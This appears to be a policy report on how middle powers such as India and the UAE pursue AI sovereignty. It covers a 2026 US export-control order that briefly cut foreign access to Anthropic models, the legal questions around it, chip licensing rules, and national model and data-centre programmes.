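The White House denies that the government made this decision. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) insisted that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and pointed to Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June and which rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. That is formally correct, but OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best products in one evening, which gave OpenAI strong reasons to agree. HSF Kramer makes the same point about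 the government's review of new models, which is formally voluntary but backed by the threat of sudden export controls.

By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that even American firms found the process hard to follow. The White House finished its review framework in August but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A ministry in Brasília or Pretoria that wants early access to a new model therefore has no public criteria to meet.

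The delay for GPT-5.6 was 13 days. That hardly matters to a tax office, but it could matter to a bank or a power company, because the selected partners could use the model to find flaws in widely used software before anyone else could.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which control American goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. BIS usually publishes rule changes that apply to everyone and takes comments on them. It can skip that process by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to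 stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It had never sent one that covered every foreigner.

The letter's legal citations did not obviously support such a broad order. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, one of them concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, so it is hard to see how it would justify cutting off Canadians. The other lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

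The deeper dispute is about what crosses the border when someone in Jakarta types a question into an American model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers several things that the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because anyone who has them can run the model. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses it, so a control on weights would affect only the company's foreign employees.
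- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations cover information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. The letter, however, covered the models as a whole and named no particular kind of answer.
- **Any use of the running model.** This matches what the department ordered, and it has the weakest support in existing law.

BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", but only if the exporter "releases" the technology. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access alone is not a release. A Fable user never sees the weights or the source code.

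The government's best answer is distillation, which means training one model on another's replies to a huge number of questions. If a competitor can extract a model's abilities this way, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software, which ships as object code, the machine-readable version of a program. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports, so the mere possibility of extraction doesn't seem to be enough. The analogy is good but imperfect, because Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have already distilled its models.

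Congress seems to have doubted that existing law covers remote use. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. If the bill becomes law, the department's legal position will be much stronger.

The legal doubts offer little protection to a government that buys access, because a court case takes months and Anthropic complied with the letter the same evening. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian teams had lost access to the models, sued on 23 June. Anthropic preferred to negotiate, and the department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

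### Was it aimed at allies?

European politicians called the order a "kill switch", but *The Anthropic episode*, by the France-based law professor Christakis, argues that it was worded to cover only foreigners because of the legal tool Washington used. Christakis writes that Washington reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. When the company did not, he argues, officials had no quick legal way to stop Americans from using an American product. Emergency economic powers require a threat from abroad and exempt "informational materials", and the Defense Production Act is for directing production, not for recalling a product. Export controls were available at once, but they can only distinguish people by nationality. In practice, Americans lost the models too. He compares the order with US policy in the 1990s, which restricted exports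 of strong encryption but not its use at home.

Christakis concedes that the nationality rule was a poor safety filter, since it barred a French hospital's security team but not American criminals. He also concedes that the process was secret and rushed, that Washington gave allies no notice, and that the episode exposed a real dependence on one government's decisions.

This explains 12 June convincingly, but it explains less well how a security dispute then turned into a system that ranked customers partly by country. By 26 June officials were choosing recipients by name and could have included allied banks or power companies, but Semafor describes the list as one of US institutions. It also reports that Washington had worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecom company. On 2 July, after the controls had ended, Axios' *Trump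 puts allies on notice* (2026) still described the administration as blocking allies from the most powerful models, and noted that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

The next order could also be more selective. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy during the episode so that it may collect data on users' citizenship. The shutdown was global because the company couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. If it becomes able to, Washington could cut off foreign users without cutting off Americans, and domestic pressure to reverse the decision would be weaker.

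The US government has a commercial reason not to cut allies off. Since July 2025 it has run a programme to sell them complete packages of American chips, models and software. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the embargo on Anthropic's models made the programme's strategy look irrelevant to the people in charge. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, expects the embargo to strengthen other countries' ambitions for sovereign AI. But customers can leave an unreliable supplier only if they have an alternative. Leicht, an analyst quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), thinks no other country, including China, is close enough in data centres or chips to make Washington hesitate.

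### Did customers leave?

There was a lot of talk about leaving. In France, Jordan Bardella urged support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, at the opposite end of politics, spoke of a "digital colony". The research firm Gartner told its clients that this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and probably not the last. HSF Kramer advised companies to review their contracts and prepare to lose a model suddenly.

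Evidence that customers moved is much thinner. Nobody seems to have published figures, and the best-documented reaction, Legion's lawsuit, was an attempt to get the American model back. That isn't very surprising, since the shutdown lasted 19 days and both Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's models stayed up. Moving from Anthropic to OpenAI would also have left a company just as exposed to the Commerce Department, as OpenAI's customers learned two weeks later.

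Christakis also warns that if European banks and hospitals dropped American suppliers altogether, they would be weaker, at least in the short run, without the best tools for finding their own security holes. The episode probably changed plans more than purchases, because a national model takes a year or more to affect what anyone buys.

### Chips

A US cutoff of chips would take effect more slowly. The Commerce Department can stop a country from buying more chips, but the country's existing chips would keep running.

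In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy advanced chips with few limits. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy almost none. All other countries, including India, the UAE, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, were in the middle tier, which capped the total computing power each country could import. The rule also placed controls on the weights of some AI models for the first time.

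Chip companies and foreign governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but gave few details. For a year and a half, buyers could not be sure which parts still applied.

At least part of the replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights. It restores older licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which are roughly the countries that raise security or missile-proliferation concerns or are under arms embargoes. It also adds licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, on the ground that chips sent there might end up in China.

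Those five additions have an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. The table shows how the rules apply to the five countries in this report. The UAE, India and South Africa are not on the list of additions, so their rows are based on the Commerce Department's long-standing country groups. The UAE is in group D:4, while India and South Africa are in none of the three groups.

| Country | Licence for a local buyer of advanced chips? | Licence for an American-owned data centre there? | Reason |
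|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | No | Outside the listed groups |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | Older requirement, restored |
| Brazil | Yes | No, but the seller must report the sale | New requirement |
| Indonesia | Yes | No, but the seller must report the sale | New requirement |
| South Africa | No | No | Outside the listed groups |

The exception gives American cloud companies an advantage, even though BIS may grant most licence applications. If the Brazilian government wants a thousand advanced chips for a public data centre, its supplier must get a licence from Washington first, whereas a supplier sending the same chips to a Microsoft data centre in São Paulo need only file a report. A rule meant to keep chips away from China thus makes renting from an American company easier than building a national facility. The rule also covers transfers within a country, so a Brazilian university that wanted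 to pass its chips on to a ministry could need permission.

Another part of the rule applies everywhere, including India and South Africa. It requires a licence for chips that the seller knows will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The bureau says this is meant to stop such companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026).

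BIS sets the threshold in units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The threshold is 12 million, or about 760 H100s. That is small for a commercial data centre, and smaller than the cluster that pretrained A.X K1. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several sites, because BIS adds up data centres that share workloads over a network. The control still applies after delivery, so an operator that later signs up a large Chinese customer may need a licence it did not need when it bought the chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to new chips.

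A data centre in Malaysia that rents a thousand advanced chips to Chinese firms now needs American permission to expand, which is a problem for a country that wants to stay on good terms with both the United States and China.

### What China can withhold

China's influence comes mostly through models, because its companies publish the best open-weight ones. Countries keep what they have already downloaded, but Chinese companies can withhold new versions. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights. Alibaba had an ordinary commercial reason, since a company can charge more for a model that nobody else can run. Still, a team like ThaiLLM that builds on Alibaba's models has to look elsewhere for a base as strong as Alibaba's best.

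A middle power can still look elsewhere for open models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month, and Amazon released Ergo in December. One company closing its best model is a warning that the supply of open models could shrink, but that supply is far from gone.

If every developer stopped releasing open-weight models, the damage would build up gradually. The best open-weight model already trails the frontier by about three months, so a country relying on it would be roughly fifteen months behind a year later, minus any ground it could make up by post-training the model itself. The gap would do the most harm in cyber defence.

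American chip rules could slow the supply of Chinese models too. Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, a practice the November rule restricts. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. This may be an overestimate, since Moonshot has an interest in making the rules look harmful. Woodward and Rogoyski still have good reason to call open weights a hedge more exposed to politics than people commonly assume, because a decision in Washington about data centres in Malaysia could delay the next model a ministry in Indonesia plans to download.

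They also call it a more capable hedge than people assume, and events since June support that view. K3.1 Pro roughly matched the closed model Mythos 5 in AISI's November test. By that one measure, an ability that Washington had restricted to approved American institutions in June was free to download less than five months later. But running K3.1 Pro still takes advanced chips, and a public data centre in Brazil or Indonesia now needs an American licence to buy them.

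## What has India chosen?

India can buy advanced AI chips without an American licence, but Brazil and Indonesia no longer can. The Indian government subsidises Indian companies' rental of those chips and is backing 20 Indian models. It also spent months of 2026 asking Washington for access to Claude Mythos, a model no Indian developer can match.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore, about $1.25 billion at the time. In the official announcement, PMINDIA's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, the government promises to secure India's "tech sovereignty" through seven programmes covering computing, models, datasets, applications, skills, startup funding, and safety, which includes India's safety institute. The budget is small for that ambition. The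 computing for a single training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, a ninth of the five-year budget, excluding the experiments that lead up to it.

Chips take the largest share. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) cites an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, that puts computing subsidies at over 40 percent of the total. Private cloud companies bid to supply each type of chip at an hourly price, and the government pays part of it. A government release, *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (Press Information Bureau, 2025), lists the lowest bid for a single Nvidia H100 on demand as ₹153 an hour. The state covers up to 40 percent, according to *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* (Free Press Journal). With the full subsidy, an H100 would cost ₹92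 an hour, or about a dollar, which is half the market price assumed in the cost estimates above. In *Transforming India with AI* (Press Information Bureau, 2025), the government advertises an even lower rate of ₹65, presumably an average that includes cheaper chips.

By December 2025 the government had "onboarded" 38,000 chips, against an original target of 10,000, though onboarded chips are not necessarily running. In mid-2025, when the government had approved 34,333 chips, Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported that about 17,300 were in place.

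It is harder to judge how much the chips are used. In July 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that the Mission had granted 9.3 million chip-hours to 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That would keep 38,000 chips busy for about ten days, and is not much more than the 8.3 million chip-hours the Allen Institute used for its Olmo 3 models alone. Either the count leaves out the biggest allocations, such as those to developers of national models, or the subsidised part of the fleet is much smaller than the headline number.

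The Mission chose its model developers through an open call, which drew 506 proposals by the end of April 2025. Officials picked Sarvam AI on 26 April to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters for government services. On 30 May, after several rounds of expert evaluation, they added Soket AI (another 120-billion-parameter model), Gnani AI (a voice model) and Gan AI (a speech-generation model). Eight more developers followed in September. The 12 developers now have approval for 12 large language models and eight smaller, specialised ones.

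In return for subsidised computing, the government gets a small stake in at least one company, Sarvam. Free Press Journal, citing the Economic Times, reported in June 2026 that Sarvam had given the government debentures (a form of debt) that must convert into shares. The government expected to end up with 1 to 2 percent of the company, which would be worth $15 million to $30 million at Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion.

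That is a reasonable return on a subsidy, but it gives the government little say over the company. HCLTech, an Indian IT company, led Sarvam's latest funding round, and the American investors Bessemer Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures also took part. Sarvam's publication of its weights protects the public more, because ministries could keep running the models they had already downloaded if the company failed or a foreign buyer took it over.

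### The models so far

The table lists the main models in order of release. "Unclear" means the developer's public descriptions do not show whether it pretrained the model itself.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Origin | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-1 | Sarvam AI | 2024 | 2 billion | Home-trained | Indian-language text |
| Sarvam-M | Sarvam AI | May 2025 | 24 billion | Adapted from a French model | Chat and reasoning in Indian languages |
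| BharatGen | Consortium led by IIT Bombay | June 2025 | 2.9 billion (first text model) | Home-trained | Shared base for startups and researchers |
| Sarvam 30B and 105B | Sarvam AI | February 2026 | 30 and 105 billion | Home-trained | Assistants, software agents, public services |
| Varya | Avataar AI | June 2026 | 14 billion | Unclear | Video |
| EKA-1 | Soket AI | By November 2026 | 120 billion planned | Unclear | Defence, health care, education |
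| Chariot-1 | Chariot AI | November 2026 | Three sizes | Home-trained | Text and speech |

Sarvam-M caused an argument because it was built on Mistral Small, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Sarvam disclosed this, but it had won the contract for India's sovereign model only a month before. Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, publicly called the result embarrassing and pointed out that only 23 people had downloaded the model in its first two days. The government's 30 May release listed Sarvam-M among the company's achievements without mentioning Mistral.

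The criticism of the label was fair, but adapting Mistral's model was a sensible engineering choice, since pretraining a 24-billion-parameter model would have cost far more. The download count is also weak evidence, because customers could use the model through Sarvam's own service without downloading it. Still, the episode probably made adaptation politically harder in India, and Sarvam pretrained its next two models from scratch.

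It released them in February 2026, the month when New Delhi hosted the India AI Impact Summit. Britain had started this series of international meetings in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, but "safety" was no longer in the title when India hosted. India, the 2026 chair of BRICS, was the first host in the developing world. The government planned the event largely as a showcase, with contests for startups and an exhibition of more than 300 companies and institutions from India and over 30 other countries. At the summit, Michael Kratsios of the White House urged governments to adopt the American AI stack.

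BharatGen is closer to a public utility than Sarvam is. The government funds it outright, and a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay builds it. It handles text, speech and images in 22 Indian languages. Its models are small, so other teams can run them cheaply and train them further.

Chariot-1 handles Indian scripts in a way that an Indian laboratory might try but a foreign one has less reason to. Most Indian scripts descend from the ancient Brahmi script and still have matching letters. For example, Hindi क, Bengali ক and Tamil க all stand for "ka". A standard tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats them as unrelated symbols. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that Chariot's IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters, which lets a model apply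 what it learns from Hindi text to Bengali.

The developers report up to 2.5 times fewer tokens on Indian text than with OpenAI's tokenizer, and 5 to 8 percent better performance in Indian languages for the same computing. Because providers charge by the token, using fewer tokens could cut the price of a Tamil conversation by up to 60 percent. The ministry describes Chariot as one of the first four teams it selected, but no company of that name was on the 2025 list, so one of the four has probably changed its name.

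Other developers are further behind. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that Gnani, Gan AI, Fractal, Tech Mahindra and Shodh AI expect to release models over the next 12 to 15 months. It also quotes an official as saying that some Indian models have reached "up to 80 per cent" of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not explain what was measured, and a model can score 80 percent as high as a leading model on an easy test yet fail at the tasks people would pay the leading model to do. Business Today's August ranking put India's models last for quality, and even Sarvam's upgraded model compares with one of Google's light, cheap ones.

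Usage figures are scarce. The best are for Bhashini, a government translation and speech platform that combines more than 350 AI models and covers 20 Indian languages. It passed one million downloads between July 2022 and the end of 2025, a modest number for a country of 1.4 billion, and had more than 450 active customers, including the body that runs the railways' information systems. Sarvam works with the authority behind Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, but there are no public figures from that partnership for how many people talk to its models.

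### Getting access to Mythos

India wanted access to Mythos for the same reason as other countries. Its IT ministry and Nasscom, the software industry's association, held meetings to seek access in the spring of 2026. On 8 June, Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that fewer than ten Indian organisations, some public and some private, had received Mythos Preview. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations would name the recipients.

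The American order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came four days later, on a Friday. A few hours before Lutnick's letter that day, the IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, launched the Varya video model in Delhi. The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026) quotes him calling it an answer to people who thought India could not build models. Varya may well be a good product (Avataar says ₹100 buys 211 seconds of video), but it cannot find security flaws in a power company's software.

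Washington lifted its controls on 30 June. Three days later, Krishnan said India was still talking to "American counterparts" about joining Project Glasswing, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). In mid-July he described a formal process under negotiation with both the US government and Anthropic, and said export restrictions remained a hurdle. So Anthropic could legally serve foreigners again, but in practice a foreign government still had to go through Washington.

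Without waiting for Mythos, India's cyber agency, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), set up a sandbox, which officials called a "war room". Staff there used other AI models to search code for flaws, fix them and practise working securely. Krishnan called this a dry run for Mythos but did not name the models used.

On 3 July Krishnan estimated that existing models could do 60 to 70 percent of the *testing exercise*, but ten days later *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (IANS, 2026) gave the figure as the share of Mythos's *capabilities* that the substitutes offered. The earlier version is more believable, since much security testing is routine. The later one is hard to interpret because there is no clear way to express hacking ability as a percentage. In the joint British and American test on browser flaws, the open-weight Kimi K3 never took control of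 the target, while the best closed models did so about half the time. If CERT-In's substitutes were similar, they could have found many ordinary bugs but missed the ones that a capable attacker would use.

The European Union got access sooner. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported on 10 September that the agency was already testing Mythos 5. Sources in India's IT ministry confirmed CERT-In's access on 3 November, almost eight weeks later and four months after Krishnan's first account of the talks.

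CERT-In is using the model with limited data in an isolated environment and will expand its tests slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. The caution makes sense because an agency that asks a foreign company's model to find vulnerabilities in its national systems risks giving that company, and possibly the company's government, a list of them.

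The day after the ministry confirmed CERT-In's access, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in a British test. India could have run that model on its own chips without anyone's permission. But it would have had to trust a Chinese model inside its security agency, and relying on open weights from the start would have left it with a weaker model from June to November. CERT-In's four months of negotiation got it a model of this quality very little sooner than open weights would have, though nobody could have known that in July.

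### The argument that the shutdown started

India is Anthropic's second-largest market, so the June order affected many Indian companies at once. Within two days, there were calls for a national AI fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year and for wider use of open-source models, including Chinese ones (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*).

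Every year, the proposed fund would spend nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, so one year's money would buy about one cluster, and later years' money could pay for staff and training runs. That might be enough for an Indian laboratory to compete with the better Chinese ones. It would not guarantee a model like Mythos, nor would it change where the chips are made. *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, a Digital India page, describes them as "primarily manufactured in one country".

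Open-weight models are a cheaper option, and they suit India better than they suit most middle powers. Indian operators need no American licence for the chips to host them, and the Mission has already lined up the cloud companies. However, the best open models are Chinese, and India's relations with China are poor. Amazon's Ergo is an American open-weight alternative, but it is about three months further behind the frontier.

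A third position is that India should worry less about who makes the models and more about using them. India's IT industry has $300 billion in annual revenue and six million workers, and the country's comparative strength is building software for other people. Vaishnaw took this position on 6 November, saying the government was "very focused on making India the application capital of the world", especially in farming, health care and education, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

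Application builders can switch between models, which gives them some protection against a cutoff. But an application sold to a hospital in Ohio or a bank in Frankfurt competes with others running on the best model available, so a strategy of building applications makes reliable access to frontier models more important for India. India also still needs a fallback.

Price is an argument for domestic models. OpenAI charges less than $5 a month for a subscription in India, but Hemant Mohapatra of the venture capital firm Lightspeed argues that India has to serve huge numbers of people at still lower prices, which means building and running models locally. 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026), which reports his view, adds that as of the end of August, Sarvam planned to release a trillion-parameter model within six months. That model would be almost ten times the size of Sarvam's largest so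 far, but still smaller than the top American and Chinese ones. Mohapatra invests in AI startups, so he has an interest in the argument for building locally. One could also object that OpenAI already sells at a price Indians will pay.

Sahdev accepts the goal of Indian models but would favour spending on language data over subsidising computing. Computing gets cheaper every year whether or not India subsidises it, and a chip is nearly worthless after about eight years. Text and speech in India's many languages will not become available unless someone in India collects them. The scarcity of Hindi web text supports his argument, and good data keeps its value when a new base model is released.

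He goes too far in treating computing power as something India can always buy later. The chip subsidy also puts chips in India, which would matter a lot if Washington moved India onto its licence list, as it did with Brazil and Indonesia in November. The government could reasonably keep the subsidy and still spend more on data than it does now.

### What the government has done since

The government has funded and endorsed all of these positions without fully committing to any. By far the largest sum went to chips. On 31 August it opened Semicon 2.0, a $13.4 billion fund that covers up to half of early costs for chip designers and 30 percent of capital spending for makers of chip equipment. Vaishnaw hopes for self-sufficiency in chips in about six years, and officials are finishing a plan for an Indian AI chip. That schedule looks very unlikely for the advanced chips that AI needs, since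 China has spent far more over a longer period and still trails Nvidia. The government has also ordered a 1.1-exaflop AI system, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026).

A larger budget for models may be coming. In late September the Hindi newspaper Jagran reported a demand that Punjab receive its fair share of a central "National Frontier AI and Compute Fund" of ₹20,000 crore. That is almost twice the IndiaAI Mission's budget, but only two-fifths of the annual funding people were asking for in June. It is unclear whether the cabinet has approved the fund or over how many years the government would spend it.

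The biggest change under discussion would limit the state's use of foreign models. Senior officials, speaking anonymously, told Business Standard on 9 November that the government would probably push state-run critical sectors such as defence and aerospace towards Indian models. It might also ask critical central and state departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely. The armed forces are already building language models that run without any outside connection, and officials have asked them to consider the Mission's models too. The government has not yet made a formal decision.

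A blanket ban would be a mistake if it covered cybersecurity. Defence ministries have good reasons to keep planning documents off foreign servers, and an Indian model is probably adequate for summarising and translating them. But security teams need to find flaws before attackers do, and a team whose model trails the frontier starts at a disadvantage. The officials floated the ban six days after CERT-In got Mythos, so either they mean to exempt CERT-In or the government has not yet reconciled the two policies.

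Outside the critical sectors, nobody is proposing to exclude foreign companies. OpenAI announced an office in New Delhi in August 2025, and Anthropic announced one in Bengaluru, Sarvam's home city, that October. The UAE is funding a supercomputer in India. The government is happy for an Indian software company to rent Claude from an American firm with local staff, run a downloaded Chinese model on subsidised chips, or call Sarvam's model at $0.15 per million tokens.

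## What have the UAE and its Gulf partners chosen?

The UAE trains its own models and publishes their weights, as Indian developers do, but it has tied its computing much more closely to the United States. State-backed laboratories in Abu Dhabi have released models since 2023. The government has also welcomed American cloud companies, bought American chips and agreed to host a data-centre campus whose main user will be OpenAI. Training the models took computing worth millions or tens of millions of dollars, while the campus will cost tens of billions. The UAE needs an American licence for the campus's advanced chips.

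The models are far behind the frontier, but they are a fallback that no one abroad can take away. The campus gives the UAE a place in the American supply chain, on terms that Washington can change.

### Falcon, Jais and K2

Abu Dhabi has three main model families. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body, makes Falcon. G42, the emirate's AI company, developed Jais with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the American chip company Cerebras. MBZUAI also leads K2, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi models. The table also includes Nanda, a Hindi model that G42 and MBZUAI made for India.

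| Model | Released | Parameters | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | 40 billion | Home-trained |
| Jais | August 2023 | 13 billion | Home-trained |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | Home-trained |
| K2 | 2024 | 65 billion | Home-trained |
| Jais, adapted versions | 2024 | 7 to 70 billion | Adapted from Meta's Llama 2 |
| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | 0.5 to 34 billion | Home-trained |
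| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | Adapted from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | Home-trained |
| Jais 2 | December 2025 | 8 and 70 billion | Home-trained |
| Nanda 87B | December 2025 | 87 billion | Adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1 |

TII trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at once in Amazon's cloud. That took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations by the rule of thumb for pretraining, roughly a twenty-sixth of California's threshold. On release, the model scored 68.7 on Hugging Face's ranking of open models, a little ahead of Llama 2, which scored 67.4 with fewer than half as many parameters. This put an Emirati team at the top of the open-weight field, though it had relied on an American company's computers to train the model.

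Falcon has since lost that position. The largest Falcon-H1 model, from 2025, has 34 billion parameters, while Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion. CNAS's finding that domestically trained national models are far behind the frontier applies to the Emirati ones too. A 34-billion-parameter model is cheap to host, so the smaller Falcon models may be more useful to a bank or ministry than a bigger one.

The licences have varied. TII first asked commercial users of Falcon 40B for royalties, then switched within weeks to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. TII released Falcon 180B under its own licence, which restricts companies that want to sell hosted access to the model. MBZUAI went furthest with K2, publishing the training data, the code, and the intermediate and final weights, so researchers in other countries can check what went into the model.

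Jais was built because Arabic, like Hindi, is short of web text. Its first version was trained on 395 billion tokens, of which 116 billion were Arabic and most of the rest English, so that the model could transfer skills from English to Arabic. In 2024 the team also adapted Llama 2, then returned to pretraining its own model for Jais 2. Few other national projects have tried both adapting an existing model and pretraining a new one for the same language.

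### The bargain with Washington

G42 once worked with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, which worried the Biden administration. In 2024 the company had about four times as much computing power in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *G42's US compute 4x higher than in the UAE*. By then it had begun removing Chinese equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the Biden administration supported that partnership while putting new limits on chip exports.

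The Trump administration offered much more. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus, starting with a 1-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States and described G42 as the consortium's leader. G42's partners in Stargate UAE are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

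The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other advanced technology, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Emirati side of the deal is nearly a state party, since Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

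The US government kept control over the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* cites reported agreements that let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Buyers in the UAE still need a US licence, so the country needs continued American approval to expand its computing capacity.

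The deal covered hardware and apparently gave the UAE no special access to models. Press reports did not name the UAE among the countries that got Mythos Preview, and the June order against Fable 5 cut off Emirati users along with everyone else.

K2 Think also complicates the promise to leave China, because it started from Alibaba's Qwen. MBZUAI and G42 released it four months after Trump's visit. Downloading a published model creates no continuing tie to Alibaba, and there is no sign that Washington objected. But Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a think tank, expects American agencies to scrutinise countries that use Chinese open-weight models at scale, much as they did with Huawei equipment. MBZUAI has since pretrained K2-V2 from scratch, which removes the problem for models built on it.

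### How much of the campus is running

Probably none of it was in service at the start of December 2026. Epoch AI put the site's working capacity at zero on 18 November and expected 200 megawatts in December. In early December, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, said it had finished the two buildings for those 200 megawatts. The site was entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and machines before regular use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

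The first 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the planned campus, but they are still a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings will hold the equivalent of 253,000 Nvidia H100s. At the useful speed assumed earlier for an H100, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a training run at California's threshold would take

10^26 ÷ (253,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 990,000 seconds

or a little over 11 days. An Emirati laboratory with two free weeks on this cluster could do enough arithmetic to take the UAE out of the middle-power category as Schwab and colleagues define it. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to be the user, however, and thinks that G42 probably owns the chips. The UAE would then be the landlord of a frontier developer, which earns rent and goodwill but gives Emirati researchers no computing unless the lease reserves some for them.

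Epoch AI's median forecast for the full gigawatt is January 2028, with computing power equivalent to about 2 million H100s and a capital cost of $37.9 billion. At 100,000 chips a year, the UAE would have received two or three years' allowance by then, so each chip would have to match seven to ten H100s. That would require Nvidia's newest generations of chips and US approval to export them.

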